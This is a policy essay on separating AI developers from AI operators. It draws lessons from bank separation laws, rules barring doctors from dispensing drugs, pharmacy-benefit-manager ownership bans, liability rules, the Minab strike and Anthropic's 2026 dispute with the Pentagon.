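*The Volcker Rule and Corporate Bond Market Making in Times of Stress* (Jack Bao, Maureen O'Hara and Xing Zhou, 2018) looked at trading in corporate bonds just after their credit rating was cut, when many investors want to sell at once. These bonds became harder to trade after the rule took effect. Banks covered by the rule bought and held fewer of them, and dealers not covered by it made up only part of the difference. The study didn't try to measure whether the rule made banks safer.

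A ban on developers running hospital tools could have a similar side effect. During an outage, a developer's engineer might hesitate to take over the triage tool for an hour, even at the hospital's request, because a regulator could later count that as running the tool.

### Britain's ring-fence

Britain allowed one group to own both retail and investment banks, but a 2013 law that took effect in 2019 requires large groups to keep ordinary deposits and payments in a legally separate bank, away from investment banking. The rules now apply to groups with at least £35 billion in retail deposits, according to Linklaters' *HM Treasury set out plans to ease ring-fencing rules for banks*. They cover Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander UK.

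The barrier stopped investment banking arms from drawing on retail deposits, which affected parts of the market that the reform hadn't targeted. Chavaz and Elliott (2026), in *Side effects of separating retail and investment banking*, compared banks that had to restructure to different degrees. They found that the affected groups cut their participation in large shared loans to big companies. The retail banks put the deposits into mortgages instead, which made borrowing cheaper for households.

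But the extra lending gave the biggest banks a larger share of the mortgage market. Smaller banks lost customers and turned to riskier borrowers. Chavaz and Elliott conclude that separation doesn't clearly make the banking system more stable. Their study covers normal times, but the ring-fence is mainly meant to protect depositors and taxpayers in a crisis.

In July 2025 the government said that it would reform the ring-fence but not scrap it (Gerace, 2025, *UK bank ring-fencing regime to be reformed but not scrapped, government says*). The resulting HM Treasury review, *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth*, published in May 2026, proposed letting ring-fenced banks offer more products and services and examined whether banking groups should be able to share resources across the ring-fence more freely. Some of the changes need legislation, which the government plans to include in a Financial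 Services and Markets Bill. A consultation on the reforms closed on 8 September.

MPA's *UK banks gain more lending flexibility under revised ring-fencing regime* reports that the changes could free up £80 billion in additional business lending. Banks may choose to lend less than that.

The United States and Britain both loosened their rules over time, although Britain has kept its basic barrier. In both countries, the affected firms had a strong interest in looser rules, and memories of the crisis that had prompted the original ones were fading. An AI separation law would probably face the same pressure, perhaps sooner, because developers could argue with each new model that the limits were holding back something useful.

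### How far the banking comparison applies to AI

The conflict of interest in banking has a close parallel in AI. A developer knows things about its model that hospitals don't, just as a bank knew things about its borrowers that investors didn't. Separate ownership would let someone other than the developer decide whether to install a doubtful version, but the developer would still want to sell the model and could still withhold bad test results.

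Deposit insurance has no direct counterpart in AI. Part of the case for separation in banking is that the government guarantees deposits, which makes it easier for banks to take risks with other people's money. No government insures hospitals against the failure of an AI model. A government might rescue a developer that many hospitals relied on, but it would make that decision in an emergency, whereas it promises in advance to protect depositors.

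Bank failures can also spread through balance sheets. If one bank can't repay what it owes another, the second may fail too. A hospital that loses its triage tool has to go back to sorting patients by hand, which could be dangerous on a busy night, but this doesn't make the tool fail at other hospitals.

Separate ownership wouldn't prevent hospitals from sharing a weakness if their tools all run on the same model. Suppose fifty hospitals use tools from fifty operators with no financial connection to one another, and every tool depends on one developer's model. A bad update could affect all fifty hospitals on the same day, though operators that tested updates at different times might catch the fault before it reached every hospital.

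Glass-Steagall had a similar gap because it let banks hold unlimited amounts of US government bonds. A sharp fall in their value could have hurt every bank at once, however strictly the law separated banks from securities firms. Regulators limit how much of its money a bank can put into many other kinds of asset. The equivalent for AI would be to limit how many of a region's emergency departments could rely on one model, or to require each department to keep a tested backup from another developer.

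## What separation did in medicine

Doctors who sell drugs, like banks that sell bonds, have a conflict of interest because they profit when customers follow their advice. Several countries have tried to stop doctors from selling the drugs they prescribe, and researchers have measured how prescribing changed.

### Who does what with a drug

A manufacturer develops a drug and tests it, first in the laboratory and then in people. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviews the results and decides whether the company may sell the drug. A doctor decides which patients should take it. A pharmacist checks the prescription for problems, such as a dangerous combination with another drug, and dispenses the drug.

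The law keeps the regulator independent of the manufacturer, and in many countries it also separates the doctor from the pharmacist. But it does not separate development from testing. Manufacturers design and pay for the trials of their own drugs, though they often hire contractors to run them. To manage this conflict of interest, the FDA can stop a trial before any patient takes the drug, inspect the clinics that took part, and reanalyse the data itself.

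American law doesn't generally stop a manufacturer from owning companies further down the supply chain either. From 1993 to 2003, the drug maker Merck owned Medco, which managed drug benefits for employers and insurers and ran a mail-order pharmacy. In 1998, the FTC alleged that Medco had favoured Merck's drugs over competing ones. The FTC settled the case with conduct rules, including limits on sharing rival manufacturers' confidential information, and let Merck keep Medco.

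### Taiwan's in-house pharmacists

In much of East Asia, doctors traditionally sold drugs from their own clinics. Taiwan set out to end this in 1997, but doctors lobbied to keep dispensing. According to *Pharmacist Workforce at Primary Care Clinics*, a survey of Taiwanese clinics, the government followed Japan's example and let clinics hire their own pharmacists. A clinic could therefore comply by hiring one, and its owner still kept the profit on every drug.

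The policy took effect at different times in different regions. In *Impact of Separating Drug Prescribing and Dispensing on Provider Behaviour* (2003), Chou and colleagues used regions where it had not yet taken effect as a comparison group. At clinics without a pharmacist, the probability that a visit ended with a prescription fell by 17% to 34% relative to the comparison group, and drug spending per visit fell by 12% to 36%. At clinics with their own pharmacist, the policy had no measurable effect. Total health spending did not fall.

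This is some of the most direct evidence that separating jobs may achieve little if the same owner still collects the profit. A developer that set up an internal team to approve its own triage tool would be somewhat like a clinic that hired a pharmacist. The affiliates of American banks in the 1920s seem to have done better, but they had their own capital and directors, while the pharmacist was only an employee.

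Clinics chose whether to hire a pharmacist, which weakens the comparison. Those that earned the most from drugs had the most reason to hire one, and they might have resisted change under any rule. The study measured prescriptions and spending, so it can't show whether patients were healthier.

### South Korea's stricter ban

South Korea went further in July 2000, when it barred doctors from dispensing most drugs to outpatients and pharmacists from selling antibiotics without a prescription. Drug sales had brought in more than 40% of revenue at many clinics. As *Antimicrobial Resistance Determinants and Future Control* explains, doctors had made up for low medical fees by prescribing large amounts of antibiotics and similar drugs.

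Doctors went on strike repeatedly that year. To settle the dispute, the government raised their fees by as much as 44%, so patients and insurers paid for part of the reform. Other governments avoided such a fight by asking for less. Malaysia separated prescribing from dispensing only in government facilities. Japan paid clinics more for writing prescriptions if they didn't dispense drugs, and cut the fees for clinics that did.

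Antibiotics don't work against viruses, so if doctors had been prescribing them for profit, Korea's ban on doctors dispensing drugs should have reduced antibiotic prescriptions most for patients with viral infections. *Antibiotic Use Following a Korean National Policy to Prohibit Medication Dispensing by Physicians* (Park et al., 2005) compared insurance claims from before and after the ban and found this pattern.

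| Patients given antibiotics | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Viral illness | 80.8% | 72.8% |
| Bacterial illness | 91.6% | 89.7% |

The ban applied nationally, so the study had no unaffected region for comparison, and the fee increases could have changed doctors' behaviour too. But higher fees are an unlikely reason for antibiotic prescribing to fall mainly for viral illnesses. Even after the ban, almost three-quarters of patients with a virus still got an antibiotic from a doctor who no longer sold it. Habit and patients' expectations probably mattered more than profit.

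Sources disagree about what happened next. *Antibiotic use in South Korea from 2007 to 2014* describes a decline since the ban. But *Changes in Antimicrobial Usage Patterns in Korea* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2018) found that use of antibiotics and related drugs rose by about half between 2002 and 2013, from 15.9 to 24.2 standard daily doses per 1,000 people. Either way, Korean use was still high in 2012, at 28 daily doses per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 18 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

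The ban also made prescriptions easier to track, because a prescription left a record once it had to pass from a clinic to a separate pharmacy. *Trends in South Korean antimicrobial use* notes that these prescriptions now go electronically to the national health insurer, which keeps them in a database. Since 2001 the government has also assessed how often each prescriber gives antibiotics for colds and similar infections. But *Between government policy, clinical autonomy, and market demands*, a study of the Korean system, observes that doctors in several countries have not necessarily changed their behaviour in response to such monitoring.

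Separating AI developers from operators would probably create similar records, since the two companies would have to exchange fault reports and test results in writing. A regulator could also get these records without separation by requiring an integrated developer to keep a log.

The Korean ban exempts some areas, mainly rural ones where patients would struggle to reach both a clinic and a pharmacy. An AI separation law might need a similar exception for small hospitals that couldn't find an independent operator. But those hospitals are also the least able to judge a developer's work themselves.

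### Swiss doctors who dispense

Switzerland never adopted one national rule on whether doctors may sell drugs. Its cantons run much of the health system, and some let doctors sell drugs while others leave this to pharmacists. In *Does Physician Dispensing Increase Drug Expenditures?* (2016), Kaiser and Schmid compared doctors under the two systems. They gave more weight to doctors who had close counterparts under the other system, then adjusted for the remaining measured differences. Drug costs per patient were about 34% higher where doctors could dispense.

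*Physician drug dispensing in Switzerland* compared doctors who dispense drugs with doctors who don't within a single canton, Zurich, where both worked in an otherwise similar setting. In insurance claims from 2013, dispensing was linked to greater use of drugs and of doctors' services. Patients of dispensing doctors also used more generics, which are cheaper copies of branded drugs. Profit may explain this too, because Swiss price rules let doctors earn higher mark-ups on generics, but doctors who sell drugs may also know more about what drugs cost.

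The Swiss evidence is mixed. *Supply sensitive services in Swiss ambulatory care*, which used insurance records from 2003 to 2007, found an inconsistent relationship between dispensing and costs. Patients who need a lot of medicine may also choose doctors who can supply it on the spot. On balance, the studies from all three countries make it likely that doctors prescribe more when they profit from the sale, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

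### Arkansas and the pharmacy benefit managers

The current American dispute is about pharmacy benefit managers (PBMs), which run the drug coverage in health insurance plans. When a patient collects a prescription, the PBM tells the pharmacy what the plan covers, pays the pharmacy, and bills the plan. The largest PBMs belong to groups that also own pharmacies. A PBM might pay an independent pharmacy $85 for a drug that the pharmacy bought for $90, while paying its group's pharmacy $100 for the same drug. It could also steer patients to the group's pharmacies.

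The Arkansas General Assembly's *Act 624* (2025) describes a pharmacy benefit manager (PBM) owning pharmacies as a "fox guarding the henhouse", because the same company sets the price and receives it. The Act bars a PBM from holding any "direct or indirect interest" in a permit to sell drugs at retail in the state, nearly the same words that Congress used against the coal railroads in 1906. The ban also covers a PBM's parent companies and subsidiaries, and it applies to mail-order pharmacies. According to BenefitsPRO (2025), Arkansas was the first state to pass such a ban.

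Act 624 would be fairly easy to enforce, because the state's pharmacy board could revoke or refuse to renew a permit. It also has exceptions. The board could let a banned pharmacy keep supplying certain rare drugs that patients couldn't get elsewhere, or stay open while its owner completed a sale. An employer could keep a pharmacy and a PBM that served only its own staff and their families.

The Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but in July 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas blocked it until the case is decided (*Express Scripts, Inc. v. Richmond*). The judge thought the Act probably violated the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which stops states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses without good reason. In the Act's text, legislators had complained about tactics that had driven "locally-operated pharmacies" out of business. The judge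 also thought the Act conflicted with TRICARE, the federal health programme for the armed forces, which already had contracts with some of the companies.

Arkansas already required PBMs to pay pharmacies at least what a drug cost them, pay them no less than the PBMs' own affiliates, and accept any pharmacy that met a plan's terms. The judge thought these conduct rules were apparently enough to control the conflict of interest, and that the ban therefore burdened interstate trade excessively. But Parduhn (2026) reports in *Express Scripts targeted by Arkansas pharmacies in first-of-its-kind lawsuit* that twelve independent pharmacies sued the PBM Express Scripts in September 2026 for underpaying them. They were the first to use a 2025 state law that lets pharmacies bring such claims. If they win, the judge's confidence in the conduct rules will look misplaced, although the case would also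 show that small companies are sometimes willing to challenge a company they depend on.

The companies won on other points, but the judge thought they would probably lose their claim that the ban took their property without compensation. The judge agreed that the ban would cost them a lot and upset investments they had reasonably made, but thought the law's public purpose outweighed this. A developer that had to sell its triage business might get a similar ruling.

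Arkansas appealed, and the case was still pending in July 2026, according to the law firm Mintz's *State Regulation of PBMs Subject to Robust Legal Challenges* (2026). In June, the same appeals court struck down a different Arkansas rule, which required PBMs to have pharmacies within a set distance of most patients, ruling that it interfered with ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits. The district judge had found no such conflict in Act 624, because the act regulated only who could hold a pharmacy permit. So conduct rules are not always safer in court than ownership bans.

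Tennessee passed its own ban in May 2026. To avoid Arkansas's mistakes, it exempted military and federal contracts and left out any language about protecting local pharmacies. Bloomberg Government's *Tennessee Pharmacy Law Aims to Avoid Arkansas' Fate in Court* (2026) gives the ban's start date as 1 July 2028. Two PBMs and their trade association, the Pharmaceutical Care Management Association (PCMA), have already sued.

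In its complaint, PCMA (2026) argues that independent pharmacies asked politicians to remove their competitors instead of competing on price and quality. It predicts that pharmacies would have to close, relocate or find new owners. CVS, which owns both a PBM and a pharmacy chain, says it has 1.5 million pharmacy patients in Tennessee, and it had threatened to close nearly two dozen pharmacies in Arkansas, according to News From The States' *CVS sues Tennessee over pharmacy benefit manager monopoly law*. Both have an incentive to exaggerate, but a ban could leave some patients without a nearby pharmacy if no buyer came forward.

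Congress could avoid the Commerce Clause problem, since the clause limits only the states. It passed a large package of PBM reforms in February 2026 but did not ban common ownership. In May, members of both parties reintroduced the *Patients Before Monopolies Act* (2026), which would prohibit any company from controlling both a pharmacy and a PBM or insurer. Owners would have a year to sell, according to the sponsors' summary from Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Warren Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Limit PBMs, Put Patients First*. The bill went to the judiciary committees and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. A broader bill, which would also separate insurers from many health care providers, appeared to have stalled by late May, according to Mintz (2026).

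A state that barred AI developers from running hospital tools could expect a similar lawsuit, particularly if its lawmakers had talked about helping local software companies.

### Expert buyers and approval before sale

The evidence on doctors is most relevant to the advice developers give. If OpenAI earns more when a hospital uses its models more, then when it advises the hospital on where to use AI, it is in much the same position as a doctor who sells the drugs they prescribe. The medical studies suggest that it would recommend more AI than an independent adviser would, even if its engineers were sincere.

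A law that only stopped developers from running tools would not remove this conflict, because the advice comes before the tool is in use. A narrower rule might work better, such as banning anyone from recommending a triage tool if their income depends on how much the hospital uses it.

The separation between drug manufacturers and doctors works because doctors know enough to reject a drug. They have years of training, can often choose among several companies' drugs, and may see for themselves whether a patient gets better. American courts rely on this expertise in the learned intermediary rule, under which a manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor.

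A hospital that bought a triage tool would need someone who could judge a model in the same way. That person would have to read the developer's test results, decide whether they applied to the hospital's own patients, and be able to reject the tool. A large teaching hospital might employ such people, but a regional hospital might, like Railtrack, have the authority to act but not the expertise. The job is also harder than a doctor's in one respect, because a developer may replace its model every few months, while a drug stays chemically the same for decades and doctors' experience with it accumulates.

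Approval before sale is a separate safeguard that doesn't require a change of ownership. The FDA can reject a drug even though the manufacturer ran the trials and would profit from the sales. A regulator could likewise require a trial of a triage tool before any hospital used it, whether the developer, a contractor or the hospital would operate the tool.

Approval can't replace an expert on the ward, because a trial measures how a drug or tool performs across a group of patients and may miss a fault that affects only one hospital. This is partly why doctors and manufacturers keep reporting suspected side effects after a drug goes on sale. But an approval requirement would immediately help a hospital with no AI expert.

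## Who answers for harm when developer and operator are different firms

Even a tool approved by a regulator and operated by experts will sometimes harm someone. An injured patient knows which company to sue if one company both trains the model and runs the tool, but if two companies split that work, each can blame the other. This is a serious objection to separation, though how serious depends on how the law divides the loss.

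### Two firms and a $100 million loss

Suppose a triage tool has a small chance each year of causing $100 million of harm. The developer can reduce that chance by testing updates on more kinds of patient, and the operator can reduce it by checking the tool's rankings every day. Each precaution costs the firm taking it $0.6 million a year. The expected harm each year is the chance of an accident multiplied by $100 million.

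| Who takes care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3% | $3.0m | $0 | $3.0m |
| Developer only | 1.5% | $1.5m | $0.6m | $2.1m |
| Operator only | 2% | $2.0m | $0.6m | $2.6m |
| Both | 0.5% | $0.5m | $1.2m | $1.7m |

The total is lowest when both the developer and the operator take care. A single company that did both jobs and had to pay for all the harm would take both precautions, since it would keep the full benefit of each.

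Two companies that split the loss equally would not both take care. If the developer is already testing, the operator's checks reduce the expected harm by $1 million. The operator saves only half of that, $0.5 million, but the checks cost it $0.6 million, so it stops checking and the total cost rises to $2.1 million. No other fixed split would keep both companies taking care, because the operator would need to bear more than 60% of the loss to keep checking and the developer more than 40% to keep testing, which adds up to more than the whole loss.

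The companies might fix this with a contract. The operator's checks would save the developer $0.5 million and leave the operator only $0.1 million worse off, so the developer could pay the operator $0.3 million to do them. The developer would need a way to verify that the operator was doing the checks.

A negligence rule makes a careless company pay. If the operator alone skipped its precautions, it would save $0.6 million but owe an expected $1.5 million, so it takes care. The developer does too, because skipping its own precautions would cost it an expected $2 million. But if both are careful and an accident happens anyway, neither has to pay, and the patients bear the loss. A legislature could make the developer pay in those cases, which would cost it an expected $0.5 million a year, and both companies would still take care.

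Common ownership doesn't help if the owner can't pay. A single company with only $30 million would go bankrupt after an accident and leave most of the harm uncompensated. Its expected costs would be $0.9 million if it took no care and $1.35 million, including the cost of care, if it took both precautions, so it would take neither. Both precautions would be worthwhile only if it could pay at least $60 million.

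Small independent operators could have the same problem. Even under the negligence rule, an operator with less than $40 million would save money by skipping its checks. A separation law that replaced a rich developer with small contractors could therefore make patients less safe, unless it also required the contractors to carry insurance.

In this example, who bears the loss matters more than whether one company owns both businesses. Two companies take as much care as a single company would if each has to pay for the harm its own carelessness causes and can afford to. Ownership matters more when the liability rule is poor, as with the equal split, or when a court can't tell whether the operator did its checks.

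### Product liability in Europe

The EU AI Act sets duties and fines, but it doesn't give an injured patient a right to compensation. Under Article 25, an operator that substantially modifies a high-risk tool becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. This encourages operators to leave tools unmodified, even when adapting them to local patients would make them safer.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, governs compensation for harm and treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient seeking compensation for an injury has to prove that the AI tool was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

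If a contractor builds a triage tool on a developer's model and a fault in the model makes the tool defective, an injured patient can claim full compensation from either company. The company that pays can then try to recover a share from the other. A contract between them can't limit the patient's claim. The developer has a defence if the fault lay in the contractor's design or instructions. Both companies have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence.

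This largely resolves the worry that separation would leave patients pursuing several companies, since a patient needs to win against only one. It also protects patients when a small contractor has no money, if the model was defective. The developer remains responsible for defects in updates it supplies after the sale. A company that substantially modifies the tool without the developer's involvement is liable as the manufacturer of the modified version.

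Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they presume the product was defective if the company refuses. They also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules designed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Patients could use a breach of the AI Act to establish this presumption, but not until the Act's postponed high-risk rules apply.

A hospital that only uses the tool isn't a manufacturer, so a patient who blames its staff must usually prove negligence under national law. The European Commission proposed another directive to make such claims easier when AI is involved, but withdrew it in 2025. The new rules also cover only some kinds of high-stakes harm. Individuals can claim for injury, damage to their property and some loss of data, but not for purely financial losses. A customer whose bank wrongly refused a loan because of a faulty credit-risk tool could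 not claim under them, and neither could a factory that lost a day's production when AI caused a power cut.

### Warning the expert

American courts have long divided responsibility between drug manufacturers and doctors. Under the learned intermediary rule, a manufacturer can usually warn doctors instead of patients. The rule covers only failures to warn, so a manufacturer can still be liable for a contaminated batch. It can also be liable if its warning to doctors left out a serious side effect.

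Courts have made exceptions when the doctor's role is weaker. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to protect a manufacturer that had advertised a contraceptive implant directly to women. The court reasoned that a company that markets to patients can't rely on doctors to give all the warnings.

It is unclear whether courts would extend the rule to AI triage. If they did, a developer might meet its duty to warn elderly patients with chest pain that its tool ranked them too low by telling the hospital. That would be reasonable if someone at the hospital could understand the warning and change how staff used the tool. At a regional hospital with no AI expert, the rule would shift the loss to an organisation that could do little to prevent it.

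The rule would be even harder to justify if the developer's own engineers had designed the hospital's checks, because the developer would be relying on the hospital's independent judgement after making many of the important decisions itself. Separation would make the rule easier to justify, but only if the independent operator knew enough to act on a warning.

### Ball's safe harbour for certified developers

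Dean Ball, a policy researcher then at the Mercatus Center, proposed a different way to divide responsibility. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) starts from the premise that AI will become a basic technology like electricity or the telephone network. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company just because a criminal used its lines, and Ball thinks a developer should have similar protection when customers misuse its model. Otherwise, he argues, lawyers will pursue the richest company even when another was more to blame, and judges and juries with no relevant expertise will write the first safety standards.

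Under the proposal, a government commission would license private bodies to set safety and security standards. Developers could volunteer for certification and an audit every year. In return, they would not have to pay compensation under tort law when other people's misuse of their models caused harm. A developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the commission revoked a private body's licence, every developer that body had certified would also lose protection. This rule is meant to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient body.

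The numerical example shows why certification matters. In the extreme case where every accident counted as customer misuse, a protected developer would have no financial reason to take care. The operator would bear the whole loss and still find its own checks worthwhile, but the total would be $2.6 million, higher than under the equal split. If auditors made the developer take care, the total would fall back to $1.7 million. Ball's system therefore depends heavily on annual audits, and a developer may release several models between them.

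Misuse is also hard to define in a hospital. Ball's clearest examples involve deliberate wrongdoing, such as fraud. If a contractor ran a triage tool without a nurse checking the results, a court would have to decide whether that was misuse, ordinary carelessness or a predictable result of how the developer sold the tool.

Ball's safe harbour might encourage separation, although Ball doesn't propose it. Developers would remain liable for harm from their own use of their models. A developer that ran a triage tool itself would probably keep more of the risk than one that sold access to an independent operator, so some developers might let other firms run the tools in hospitals. Ball also suggests weaker versions, such as limiting the protection to incidents that cause less than $500 million of property damage. Above that amount, a court could presume that the developer had taken reasonable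 care and let victims try to prove otherwise.

### The Minab school strike

In military targeting, the developer and the operator are usually separate already. The US military operates the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and helping commanders choose targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped the United States and Israel strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time.

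That day, a US strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that 123 children were killed. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths in total and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The role of AI is still disputed. Despite its headline, IBTimes UK says only that an unreleased Pentagon review listed reliance on Palantir's system as one of several contributing factors, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. A French summary of Bloomberg's reporting, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, also lists faulty intelligence, old images and excessive use of Maven. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg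 also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Former officials told O'Connor that AI systems in the war had largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them might not keep up. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision on the school.

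These accounts could all be true. Software that worked as designed might still recommend striking a school if its records wrongly listed the building as a military site, and an officer might then approve the strike without noticing the error. At 1,000 targets a day, the military was striking one about every minute and a half. Different teams could have reviewed targets at the same time, but the person who formally made each final decision may still have had very little time to make it.

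In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said that a human makes the final decision. He added that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). This is plausible because, according to court records, Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks its models. But a developer that doesn't know whether its model contributed to an accident can't tell whether the model needs fixing. An integrated company might have known more, though few governments would want an AI company to operate their targeting systems.

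The victims' families would probably fail if they sued in American courts. The US government has kept its immunity from claims over wartime combat and over injuries in foreign countries. In 1988 a US warship with the computerised Aegis air-defence system shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Some of the families sued the government and companies involved in building Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected all their claims.

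If courts treated Minab the same way, neither the military nor its suppliers would have to compensate the families, and the financial incentives in the $100 million example would disappear. Accountability would depend on military discipline and political pressure. The military began an independent investigation in March, but CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

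### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon and Anthropic have spent most of 2026 fighting over whether a developer can limit what a military operator does with its model. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025. Claude Gov's terms of use banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

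In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei wrote that the company based its proposals on its understanding of how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the military's expertise in running operations. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied at a meeting in February that other suppliers had not raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the department.

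On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk. In a written justification dated 2 March, the Pentagon argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and said the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

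The two sides describe that demand differently. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the justification, says Anthropic told the Pentagon in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its two limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage limits. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Neither side disputes that Amodei later told the Pentagon the company had no objection to that use.

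On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She found it undisputed that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The usage limits were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. To change the model, Anthropic would have to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers would test before using.

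A federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on 25 September in a separate case, voting two to one to uphold a designation made under another law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing tasks that the Pentagon considered necessary and covered by the contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk that the law allows the government to blacklist (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

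The disagreement is partly about timing. Anthropic may be unable to change a model once it is installed, but it still designs the next one, and the Pentagon's tests might miss a deliberate weakness. At the hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But in the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other models of this kind. That left the government's distrust of the company, and Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

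The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work. Lin's ruling was still in effect when the appeals court ruled. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

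The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, supported the Pentagon in court. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that publicly accountable officials should make decisions about war, and that a supplier that can withhold or restrict important technology is a risk even if it plans no sabotage. The concern about suppliers would remain under separation, because an operator would still depend on a developer it didn't control.

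Anthropic's limits can also be seen as a precaution, like the developer's tests in the $100 million example. The company thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and banning that use in the contract was one of the few ways it could act on that concern. If the law made developers share liability for how operators use their models, it would also have to let developers refuse uses they considered unsafe. An operator that insists on the right to every lawful use, as the Pentagon did, has a weaker case for making the developer share the cost when one of those uses causes harm.

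## Whether incidents are reported and understood

A company pays for harm only if someone discovers that its tool caused it. Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to recommend drug doses. After the developer updates the model, the tool stops adjusting for kidney function and recommends a full dose of the antibiotic gentamicin for a patient whose kidneys are failing. A doctor approves the dose, the drug builds up in the patient's blood, and the kidneys get worse. Failing kidneys can get worse without an overdose, so the staff may never suspect the software.

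### One wrong dose under two arrangements

A pharmacist who sees a high drug level in a blood test will probably be the first person to notice a problem, whoever runs the tool. The arrangements differ in what happens after the pharmacist reports it.

If the developer runs the tool, it can connect the overdose to the update and warn every hospital the same day, as in the triage example. It can also correct the model without telling anyone, because a warning would expose it to lawsuits and drive away customers. The pharmacist knows about one overdose but cannot find out that other hospitals had them too.

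If an independent contractor runs the tool, the contractor sees the doses, the developer knows what changed in the model, and each can suspect the other's software. The contractor has a reason to report a problem, since it may be able to blame the developer, but it also depends on the developer and could lose the hospital's business. A confidentiality clause might stop it from warning other contractors. If it complains to the developer, though, the complaint leaves a written record.

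Suppose, using invented numbers, that any company that recognises a fault reports it 60% of the time. An integrated developer has all the facts and recognises 90% of faults, so it reports 54% of them. Two separate companies each have half the facts and recognise only 50% of faults. If they act independently, at least one of them reports 51% of faults, so having a second company that can report roughly makes up for the missing facts. If the companies had to share what they knew, and so both recognised the same 90%, at least one would report about 76%. On these numbers, separation improves reporting only if the companies share what they know.

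### Aircraft makers and airlines

The United States separated aircraft makers from airlines in 1934. United Aircraft and Transport Corporation had owned Boeing, the engine maker Pratt & Whitney and the airlines that became United. After a scandal over how the Post Office had awarded airmail contracts, Congress passed the Air Mail Act, which barred airmail contractors from owning other aviation businesses, and the corporation split into three companies.

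Congress separated aircraft manufacturers from airlines because it was worried about collusion and concentrated power, not safety reporting. Boeing had reserved the first 60 of its new Model 247 airliners for its sister airlines, so their competitor TWA had to ask another manufacturer, Douglas, to design an alternative. But the split also left two independent companies, the manufacturer and the airline, with knowledge of each aircraft, and federal rules now require both to report problems.

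A manufacturer must report certain failures, such as a fire caused by faulty equipment, to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within 24 hours of determining that they occurred. An airline has its own list of reportable problems and about four days to report them. These duties overlap, but a manufacturer doesn't have to report a failure if it knows that someone else already has. Pilots and mechanics can also report confidentially to a system that NASA has run since 1976. The FAA can order every airline that flies the affected aircraft to fix a fault, so a warning doesn't depend on the manufacturer's goodwill.

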